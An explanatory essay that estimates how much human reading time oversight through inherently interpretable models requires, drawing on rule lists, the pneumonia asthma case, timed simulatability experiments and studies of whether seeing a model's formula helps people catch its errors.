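# Human reading time as a limit on oversight through inherently interpretable models

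## What does it mean to oversee a model by reading it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out what an AI system does, judging whether it should do that, and intervening when it should not. People do much of this work from the outside, by testing the system on sample cases, watching its outputs, or investigating after something has gone wrong. Some researchers instead build models that people can read. A model is the procedure that a computer learns from data and uses to turn an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as an estimate of the patient's risk. A readable model helps only if somebody reads it and checks what they have read, which takes hours of work. The number of hours required, and how fast it grows as models become larger and more numerous, limits how much this form of oversight can cover.

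### A model of three rules

An inherently interpretable model is one whose builders mean people to read the computation itself, with no separate explanation bolted on after training. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print a very small one. It predicts whether a person who has already come before the criminal courts will reoffend within two years:

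1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The computer works down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. If none of the three rules fits, it predicts no arrest, as it does for a man of 22 with one prior offence. A man of 19 with no prior offences fits the first rule, so the prediction is an arrest. A reader can work all this out without a computer, and could object that a woman of the same age and history gets the opposite prediction, and that the rules ignore the seriousness of the present charge.

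The list looks like a clerk's rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

*share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

The builders keep the list short by setting a penalty, λ (lambda), for each rule. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found such lists about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

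COMPAS is opaque to the judges and the people it scores because its owner keeps the formula secret. Other models, usually including large neural networks, are opaque because they are too complicated to follow. The usual remedy in both cases is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to describe the model's behaviour. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) names the two familiar methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original around a single case, and SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. With either method, the reader studies something separate from the model, whereas a reader of the rule list studies the rules that compute the answer.

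### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, argued for preferring readable models in high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, Rudin wrote, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model nine times in ten, it misleads the reader the tenth time, and the reader cannot tell when.

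Even a simple model that matches the original's outputs may compute them in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model can use race even if COMPAS does not. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the general point that post-hoc methods approximate a system's outputs but have no formal connection to how it produces them. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that post-hoc explanations can also be unreliable and even manipulated.

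Part of Rudin's argument is about data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, which somebody has to enter. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With a three-input model, only about 3 per cent will, and the person being assessed has some chance of spotting the error.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from reading the results and repairing the data. Later work mostly supports this for tables. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds one readable type, the Explainable Boosting Machine, competitive with standard opaque methods on benchmark data. Rudin has only a few early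 examples for images, and readable language models are a newer and harder case. According to *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, many practitioners still use post-hoc methods because they assume that a readable model must be less accurate.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. Rudin concedes that readable models take more effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets, supports this by showing that methods that explicitly optimise for short models take significantly longer to train. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably right for high-stakes decisions, but it only covers the time spent building the model. The time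 people spend reading the model afterwards, and rereading it when it changes, also has to be budgeted.

### "Reasonable" time

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a test of whether a person can read a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input, from the model itself, in reasonable time. The three-rule list passes easily. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only "several orders of magnitude".

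A definition that allows anything from one hour to a thousand hours of reading may be tight enough for philosophy, but it is too loose for a staffing plan, since a thousand hours is more than half a working year. The type of model does not settle whether a person can read it, because a rule list or a decision tree can grow until nobody can follow it. The label "inherently interpretable" therefore describes what the designers intended, and whether a given person can read a given model in the time available has to be measured.

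### What reading found in a pneumonia model

The best-known example of what reading a model can achieve comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one data set they ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted sum. The researchers nevertheless decided against using the neural networks on real patients.

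The reason was that a less accurate but readable system in the same project had learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthmatics whose survival depended on that care. The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct them for asthma but couldn't tell what else needed correcting.

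Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They trained a readable model that computes risk by adding up separate terms:

*risk score = baseline + one curve for each fact + one surface for each of a few pairs of facts*

A reader can view each of the model's 56 terms, 46 curves and ten pairs, as a graph. Risk rises with age wherever the age curve rises. The model scored 0.857, slightly higher than the opaque methods it was compared with, so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data. The asthma graph again showed lower risk. An expert can correct that by deleting the term or redrawing its graph, without retraining the rest of the model.

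The asthma graph is slightly weaker evidence for the power of reading than it looks, because the researchers knew from the earlier project what to expect. Their other findings are stronger evidence. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the 1990s study had noticed neither. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment, but left it for further investigation. The heart-rate graph had such an odd shape that they went back to the records and found no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the data set coded everyone in the normal range as zero. An AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the team also came to believe the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern, and a similar one for heart disease, without anyone noticing.

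The asthma term describes the data correctly, and nothing in the model marks it as a mistake. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the same model good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. A reader therefore has to know some medicine and what the model is for. This makes checking a term slower than understanding it and limits who can do it. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many hours their own reading took.

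### The whole model or one decision

In their second case study, the model predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms. The researchers picked three patients and looked at the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most, but did not try to go through all the terms.

Local reading means following the part of a model that produces one output, while global reading means understanding everything the model can do, on all inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) makes the same distinction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that someone looking for bias needs global reading, while someone who has to justify a particular decision can manage with local reading.

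Local reading can stay quick as the model grows. Rudin gives the example of a lender whose model has hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan. A refused applicant needs to see only one that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. But the applicant learns nothing about the other grounds, and neither does a regulator who reads only that refusal.

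The pneumonia model shows how much a local reader can miss. A doctor who read it one patient at a time, looking only at the six terms that raised the risk most, would have missed the asthma term in every asthmatic patient, because that term lowered the risk. Some models can't be read completely, however much reading time is available. Hybrid models, the subject of *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, send some cases to a readable component and the rest to an opaque one, so even a perfect reading covers only part of what the system does.

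How often people read a model is a separate choice from how much of it they read. A hospital can have experts go through a model once before anyone uses it, or have a doctor review every prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

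European law will require people to review every decision in at least one setting. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and override its output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a name, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work. That duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Few institutions could review every decision they make. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that government agencies make too many determinations a year for people to review them all, so they have to rely on sampling and triage.

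### The labour equation

A rough formula gives the labour of reading whole models:

*hours per year = systems × versions per year × units per version × hours per unit × readers per unit*

A unit is the smallest piece a reader checks. It is a rule in the crime example and a term in the pneumonia model, and it may be a connection or a named concept in other models. The last column gives invented values for a small organisation.

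| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Separate models that the organisation must oversee | 10 |
| Versions per year | How often each model changes enough to need a new reading | 4 |
| Units per version | Pieces to check in one version | 50 rules |
| Hours per unit | Time for one competent person to understand a piece and judge it | 2 minutes |
| Readers per unit | People who check each piece independently | 2 |

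Ten systems, each with four versions a year and 50 rules per version, have 2,000 rules to read a year. If two readers each take two minutes per rule, they need 8,000 minutes in total, or about 133 hours, which is a little over three working weeks for one person. An organisation could find that time. If each system also made 5,000 decisions a year, and both readers took two minutes on each one, reading the decisions would take a further 3,333 hours.

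The formula is crude. It treats every unit as equally hard and independent of the others, but even in the three-rule list, the third rule applies only to people whom the first two did not cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such units "cognitive chunks" and list their form and number among the things researchers still need to test. The formula also assumes that readers start afresh with each version, though a list of changes might be enough, and it leaves out the time needed to train readers and fix the problems they find. It still shows which factors to estimate, and the following sections look for realistic values for each, starting with how long people spend on models small enough to fit on a page.

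## How long do people take to work through a small transparent model?

People usually take between ten seconds and about a minute to work out one prediction from a model that fits on a page. That range comes from experiments based on Lipton's idea of simulatability, in which researchers give people a model and an input, ask what the model will predict, and record the answer and the time. The experiments also show what slows readers down, which matters more than the total times for anyone planning to read a larger model.

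### A thousand people do the computer's sums

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to run three kinds of model by hand. The first was a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The second was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The third was a tiny neural network with a hidden layer of three nodes, each of which computes a small weighted sum. For the regression and the neural network, participants filled in a worksheet line by line, so they needed arithmetic but no knowledge of machine learning.

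The inputs were two, three or five numbers with meaningless labels such as *a* and *b*. The researchers had planned a version with ten numbers but dropped it after seeing how long people took in trial runs. After each answer, they changed one input slightly and asked for the new prediction (a "what if" question). They analysed data from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

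| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the "what if" question | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Tiny neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These scores overstate how well people could work through the models, because every answer was yes or no and guessing alone would have gotten about 465 of 930 right. If each person either worked the model correctly or guessed, only about 54% simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. This estimate is crude, since people who understand a task also make mistakes, but it suggests that the logistic regression was too hard for most of these people, even though it is a weighted sum of at most five numbers and a standard example of a readable model. On the "what if" question about the network, they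 did no better than chance.

Slack and colleagues also wanted a single measure of difficulty for any type of model. They chose the operation count, the number of steps the computer executes to produce one prediction. In a decision tree, each branch point takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the computer has reached an end point, and comparing the value with a threshold. The end point adds two more.

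*operations = 3 × branch points passed + 2*

In the worked example, one input passes five branch points in the tree and takes 17 operations, while another passes ten and takes 32. The operation count for a tree depends on the input, so two people working through the same tree with different inputs can face quite different amounts of work. For the logistic regression and the network, every input takes the same number of operations.

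Participants took longer when a model required more operations. The network took noticeably longer than the other two models, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on it. The researchers suspect that participants kept going because they feared losing their pay, and that a reader with other things to do would have given up.

For decision trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but the other two model types showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. The evidence for that number is limited because only the neural networks were that large, and the experiment cannot show whether people struggled because of the length of the calculation or something particular to neural networks. A tree would need about 33 branch points in a row to reach 100 operations, and readers were already making more mistakes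 on trees at lower counts.

### Seconds per line

Slack and colleagues compared different types of model, whereas Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size of one type in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They used rule sets, which are like the three-rule arrest list except that the order of the rules does not matter. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. In the clinical version, a rule linked an alien's symptoms to suitable types of medicine. The recipe version had the same logical structure, with settings such as "weekend" in place of symptoms and foods in place of medicines.

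The researchers ran six experiments and recruited 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One pair of experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The output "antibiotics or vitamins" has two terms. Another pair varied the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of inputs that recur in several rules. The last pair varied how often the alien's symptoms or settings appeared in the rules.

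Lage and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the times of people who answered correctly. Its weights are the extra seconds the reader needs for each addition.

| Addition | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| One more output term per rule | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| One more new concept | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| One more repetition of an input | 1.90 | 0.88 |
| "What if" question instead of a plain prediction (size experiments) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

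Going from two lines to ten therefore adds about nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The repetition weights are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues write that the two size effects were statistically significant only for recipes, but according to their printed p-values, both were significant only in the clinical version. The recipe weights are somewhat smaller but have the same sign.

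These are increments, so they do not give the total time for a question. Sessions averaged 19.4 minutes and included a tutorial, some practice and 15 or 18 questions, so the average question can hardly have taken much more than a minute.

Readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of symptoms every time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. The researchers had expected names to help, as they do in ordinary writing. Names may have slowed readers down because they had to check another line to find out what a name meant. Lage and colleagues wonder whether the result would hold if the concepts were familiar or came up more often, which seems a fair doubt, since a doctor does not need to look up "fever".

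Checking a suggested answer also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than producing one, although in one of the six experiments the difference could have been due to chance. This is a problem for oversight because people often start from a recommendation the system has already made. Checking may have taken longer partly because the suggestion was a specific drug or dish, which readers first had to match to a category.

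The two teams got opposite results on "what if" questions. In all six experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants took longer to answer these questions than to make plain predictions, by roughly 9 to 21 seconds. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues answered them much faster than the first question. The difference is probably due to the study designs. Slack's participants had just run the same model and could still see their working, so they had to adjust only one part of it. Lage's participants met a new alien with each question and had to work out both the original situation and the changed one. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar case is in the same position as Lage's participants.

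Larger rule sets did not measurably reduce accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think this led them to slow down on harder tasks rather than make more errors. A reviewer with a quota of cases might put speed first and make more errors.

### The same logic on the page in different ways

The layout of a model also affects how long it takes to read. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested four formats on business students with no experience of any of them. The formats were decision tables (grids that pair combinations of conditions with outcomes), decision trees, if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. Students answered significantly faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables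 than with the other formats. Most research on readable models nevertheless concerns trees and rules, perhaps because tables become unwieldy as conditions multiply.

Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, tested a more compact way of writing rules. An ordinary rule allows one value per condition, such as "state is California and marital status is married". A multi-value rule can cover people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced. It would take eight ordinary rules to make the same predictions. The number of units in the labour equation therefore depends partly on how the designers write the model down.

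Wang gave 66 students on a machine-learning course one model from each of five methods, all trained to predict who would default on a credit card. The recorded time included both understanding the model and using it on two customers. Multi-value rule sets averaged 10 conditions, compared with 23 for Ripper and 35 for CBA, two older methods, and students took less than half as long over the rule sets as over the older models. The exception was a method that produces ordered lists, like the arrest list from Broward County. Its models averaged 15 conditions, yet students took longer over them than over unordered sets with 17, and made more mistakes than with any other method.

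In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people about trees with 3 to 11 end points that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish. On average, people took about 18 seconds to classify an animal and got 98% right. Their time depended most on how far down the tree they had to go to find the answer, and a larger tree slowed them only when the question was not trivial.

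One of Piltaver's tasks comes closer to global reading, because people had to scan the whole tree to find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that does not fly. The average time rose to 26 seconds and accuracy fell to 73%, on trees with no more than 11 end points.

### Two experiments from 2026

Recent studies mostly measure how long people take to work through readable models that imitate an opaque one. These models are post-hoc explanations, but people trace a path through a decision tree the same way whether the tree makes the decisions or imitates the model that does.

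Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people online on a neural network that judged either wine or mushrooms. Some saw a tree two or three levels deep that approximated the network, some saw a set of weights, and others saw a mixture of the two. Each person answered 80 questions. Sessions averaged 51 minutes including the tutorial and feedback, so people spent at most about 38 seconds per question on average.

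Participants predicted the network's output correctly 75% of the time for wine and 79% for mushrooms when they could see the tree. Someone who read the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, because the researchers chose cases so that the tree agreed with the network on 90% of them. When participants could no longer see the tree, their accuracy dropped to 64% for both. They had answered dozens of questions about a tree with at most three levels and still could not remember it. A reviewer who has read a model once will therefore probably need to open it again for the next case.

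The researchers also built a computer simulation of the participants' reasoning. Based on earlier laboratory work, they assumed that a person takes about one second to find and take in an item on the screen and two seconds to do a piece of mental arithmetic. The one-second figure is an assumption about people in general, but it is close to the extra second per line that Lage and colleagues measured. So a reader in the alien experiments probably spent just long enough on each additional line to see whether it applied.

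In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people traced a decision tree that imitates a program for playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The inputs, such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", were numbers with no known meaning that another neural network had extracted from the screen. A person can trace the tree perfectly by comparing these numbers with thresholds, without knowing whether a number describes a ghost or a wall. Simulatability is therefore a weak test of readability. Slack and colleagues regard it as a minimum standard, under which a model that people cannot simulate should not count as readable.

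### From ten rules to 5,000

Lage and colleagues remark that a rule set with 5,000 rules would be much harder to simulate than one with five. Their own weights give a first estimate of how much harder. The average of the two domains is about 1.1 seconds per line, so for one prediction:

*5,000 lines × 1.1 seconds = 5,500 seconds, or about 92 minutes*

The clinical weights alone give 98 minutes per decision, and the recipe weights alone give 84. Tracing 5,000 decisions a year through such a model would take about 7,600 hours, or the full-time work of roughly four people.

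The estimate extrapolates linearly to 5,000 rules, 500 times the length of the longest rule set that anyone in the experiment saw. A reader can take in ten rules on one screen without losing their place, but 5,000 would fill more than a hundred pages, and readers would tire and make more slips. Someone who handles each rule correctly 99.9% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through all 5,000 without a slip, although many slips would not change the final answer.

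Large collections of rules are also harder to work through because the rules interact. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) finds that when a method adds up the contributions of many rules, each rule may be easy to read but any single prediction is hard to reconstruct. Several rules about the same inputs can apply at once and push in opposite directions, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion. Other rules nest inside each other, with slightly different thresholds, and their effects accumulate. The reader has to find every rule that applies and keep a running total, whereas Lage's participants could treat each rule separately. A larger model is also likely to use more intermediate concepts, each of which takes about six seconds.

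Tracing a single case would take less time than this estimate, because nobody would read all 5,000 rules to do it. With a search box, a reader could find the rules that mention the patient's symptoms and ignore the rest. The format could also help, because a well-balanced tree with 5,000 end points is only about 13 questions deep, and a person tracing one case can skip all the other branches. The 92 minutes is best understood as the time it takes to glance once at every line without help from software.

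Judging rules also takes much longer than glancing at them. At the two minutes per rule in the labour equation's example, one person would need 167 hours to review all 5,000 rules once, about 110 times as long as the scan. The two-minute figure is invented, and these experiments can't supply a real one because they time only how long people take to follow rules. They do show that the equation's "hours per unit" combines at least two numbers, the time to trace a rule and the time to judge it, and that only tracing time, the smaller of the two, has been measured decently.

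### Would trained experts be faster?

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public who were paid a flat fee, which gave them a reason to hurry. Many could not do the task. Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues screened out 300 people and kept 340. The published times therefore come from the more capable members of the public, and a typical person would probably take longer or answer incorrectly.

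Lage and colleagues note that designers build such models for expert users, who would normally get some training first. The best evidence on the effect of training comes from Piltaver and colleagues, whose participants included students and people with doctorates in data mining. On simple classification, the experts took a median of 13 seconds and the students about 15. The experts got 99% right, and their error rate was about a third of the students'. When finding an unusual property, the experts took about 20 seconds and the students 23, but the experts were right 89% of the time and the students 64%.

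Training of this kind seems to make readers much more accurate but only slightly faster. The groups were small, with 19 experts and 26 students completing the full survey, and they differed in more than training. Even so, these figures give an organisation no reason to expect that hiring specialists would halve its reading time.

Piltaver's experts knew about decision trees, and the animals were familiar to everyone. A doctor reading a medical model knows the subject, which could speed up the reading. The invented aliens and meaningless letters were chosen to exclude such knowledge. Piltaver and colleagues found that people considered a tree easier to understand when its labels were meaningful, and suggest that such labels bring to mind what a reader already knows.

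Domain knowledge could equally slow the reading down. A doctor has good reason to stop and investigate the asthma term in the pneumonia model, while a lay participant who reads that an alien with a sore throat should get a certain drug has no grounds to object and moves on after a second.

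## Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

The timed experiments measured how fast people can work out a model's prediction. Oversight also requires people to notice when the prediction is wrong, and being able to calculate it helps with that much less than one would expect. In the largest set of experiments on this question, people who could see a model's formula were usually slightly worse at correcting its big mistakes than people who could not, and never measurably better.

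### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick the tests to suit the results. The simpler version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

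*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

The other version used the same two facts and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about the apartment. Some also saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what the screen showed them.

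In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. One group had no model and only estimated the price. The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's output | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
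|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden formula | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden formula | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The visible two-feature model was by far the easiest to simulate, but the people who saw it did not use it any better. Their price estimates were about as far from the model's as those of people given the hidden eight-feature version, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, since it missed the true prices by only about $180,000 on average.

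The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because each bathroom adds $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Although the formula shows how this happened, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The published statistics imply a small gap of roughly $37,000, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The gap grew to about a third of a standard deviation.

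The other odd apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People estimated the price more accurately without a model than with one. Among those with a model, people who could see its formula were further off than those who could not.

In the first experiment, showing people the model's formula had the wrong effect on both kinds of apartment. Compared with people who didn't see the formula, their estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's where the model was fairly accurate, and closer to the model's on the invented apartment, where it was badly wrong.

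### Overload, anchoring or distraction

Among the four groups that had a model, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst on all three measures in the table, and again in the repeat. They even guessed the model's output less accurately than people who saw no formula. Adding up eight products in one's head is hard, and one of the weights was puzzling. The model subtracted money for extra rooms to correct for their overlap with bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern in the groups' performance only after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

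The proposed cause is information overload, in which a screen full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment and people fail to notice that it is odd. But the experiment's design allowed another explanation. Participants guessed the model's output before making their own estimate, and those who could see the formula guessed well, so they had just arrived at a price that was far too high. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

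The third experiment fits either explanation. In it, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before learning there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing it. Showing the formula no longer did any measurable harm. People may have noticed the extra bathrooms while the screen was still uncluttered, or they may have anchored on their own earlier estimates instead of the model's.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without guessing its output first, which removed their own guess as a possible anchor. The harm from seeing the model's formula returned, again at about a third of a standard deviation. Half of the participants also saw a red message above each odd apartment, warning of its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more. For the 726-square-foot apartment, it also removed the disadvantage of seeing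 the formula. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small disadvantage remained that could be due to chance.

Anchoring therefore can't be the full explanation, and the test doesn't rule out overload. "Overload" may be too strong a word, since two weights are not much to take in, and people who saw eight were not clearly worse at catching the large errors than people who saw two. Distraction seems a better description, because someone who sees a formula may check the arithmetic, find it correct and move on.

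The warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were odd. In ordinary use, as they suggest, a second program would have to flag unusual cases. That program would probably miss faults like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, because pneumonia patients with asthma are not unusual.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people who build models for a living, whereas most people who price apartments online have never built one. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a readable model that had a graph for each fact and came from the same family as the pneumonia model. The other five worked with an opaque model and SHAP explanations.

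The researchers had set up six problems for participants to find. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, imitating a common way of filling in missing values, and this produced a spike in the age graph.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| A few misclassified cases are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
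| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education entered twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

On average, each person found 2.5 of the six problems. That average overstates how well they read the graphs, because two of the problems could be caught without them. Anyone might doubt that 1994 data describe the present, or that a handful of errors can show how to fix a model. The other four problems did depend on the graphs, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions directed them to the right graph and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a find. One user of the readable model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." By contrast, the researchers in the pneumonia project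 went back to the records after seeing an odd heart-rate graph.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who took 44 minutes on average. For each type of graph, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant. About two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Ratings were no lower among people who saw scrambled labels that presented the least important facts as the most important. Kaur (2024) cited several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused such tools and trusted them too much.

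### Confusing diagrams, and errors that people notice but leave alone

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people who might use models at work understand readable ones better than opaque ones. They recruited 168 people working in education and 168 in real estate. Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a weighted sum, and one opaque model, with or without SHAP explanations, then predicted an output and named the model's most important factor. Overall, performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and people rated the readable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a tree picked the question at the top as the most important factor, although the instructions stated which factors mattered most.

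The study by Bell and colleagues is fairly weak evidence against readable models. Participants answered one question of each type per model, spent about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey and had nothing at stake. Some misunderstood the question about importance. The study also tested comprehension, not whether participants could spot a fault. Its result still matters for planning reading time, because a tree diagram that looks self-explanatory can mislead people who have never had to read one.

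The closest recent experiments on error detection did not test readable models. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's verdicts on teaching videos and asked experts to check the verdicts. Given a planted error and a correct verdict, experts agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But they rarely changed their own ratings as a result, and time spent reviewing an output is wasted if the reviewer doubts it but leaves it in place. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested whether non-experts could tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones and found that their accuracy depended on the type of explanation they saw.

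### In defence of readable models

Much of this evidence comes from beginners who had a few minutes' practice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they tested one model in one domain on members of the public, and that doctors or data scientists might behave differently. The census study suggests that professional training alone is not enough, though experience did help. In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

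In the same survey, users of the readable model read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users, found the work less taxing and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were scrambled. They still did badly, but the comparison matters because an organisation has to choose between the tools that exist.

Poor displays also explain some of the failures. Readers learn very little from an axis labelled "score". In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a different tool used it successfully, although even experienced people needed a good tutorial. In the education half of the study by Bell and colleagues, participants who did not feel confused made their best predictions when they had more information about the model. They may have been more able, but the result suggests that extra detail does not harm everyone.

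The apartment experiments also contain the best argument that seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes. The researchers looked for faults in the model and found one by reading its weights. They saw that adding $350,000 per bathroom would give a badly wrong price for a small apartment with several bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They add that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Hundreds of participants missed the fault, but they were using the formula to price one apartment at a time and had not been asked to look for faults.

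Like the pneumonia researchers, experts have found real faults in other models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Koh and colleagues, whose model for knee X-rays based its predictions on a list of medical concepts. The predictions improved significantly after experts made corrections. However, experts have to draw up the concepts, and these often do not carry over to other tasks.

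These successes involved people who knew the subject and were trying to find or correct errors, but nobody knows how many faults they missed. Kaur and colleagues could calculate a detection rate only because they had planted the faults themselves.

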